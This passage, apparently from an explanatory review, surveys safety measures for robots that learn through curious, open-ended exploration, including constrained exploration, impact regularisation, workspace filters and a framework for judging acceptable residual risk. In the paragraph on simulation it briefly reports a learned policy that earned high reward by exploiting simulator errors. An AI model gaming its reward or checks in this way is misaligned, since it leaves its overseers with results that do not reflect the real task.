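Ecoffet and colleagues call the alternative *selective discovery*, which means finding good behaviours without ever trying a catastrophic one. They propose a simple benchmark in which a search must find as many novel policies as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall. Curiosity makes this difficult because a robot's models are often most uncertain about things it has never tried, some of which are dangerous. *ActSafe* (2024) uses uncertainty as an intrinsic reward but adds safety constraints, and proves that exploration stays safe if the robot's dynamics belong to a certain class of functions. For more complex problems, it applies the same ideas without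 the guarantee.

Another proposal, impact regularisation, limits how much the agent changes its surroundings. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) describes open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and suggests that impact regularisation might reduce its dangers. The technique would have to be applied carefully in free play, because the robot learns about objects by moving them, and ALAN even rewards the arm for causing change.

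In practice, much of the protection is simpler. *PlayWorld* uses a filter that keeps its arm within conservative workspace limits. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a legged robot built to survive random exploration, with large motors for its size and joints that can't make its parts collide. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduces falls during training, so far only in simulation, and warns that its method doesn't replace emergency stops or human supervision. Playing entirely in simulation avoids breakages but introduces another mismatch. In early experiments with the Open Ant, a policy learned a highly rewarded movement that the physical robot couldn't reproduce because it exploited errors in the simulator.

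None of this brings the risk to zero. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that full alignment is impossible for robots that keep learning, and ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. They compare such a robot to a playground, where children will inevitably fall, so the designer limits the height and softens the ground. They require the remaining risk to be limited and justifiable to the people who bear it, and the judgement to stay open to revision. They would introduce robots in stages, starting with public settings before moving to private ones. By their standard, frequent failures can be tolerable if the effects are contained and easy to repair, but a low probability doesn't excuse a catastrophic or irreversible harm. For example, an arm that drops wooden blocks onto a mat all day could be acceptable, but not one that very occasionally swings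 at head height in a room with people.
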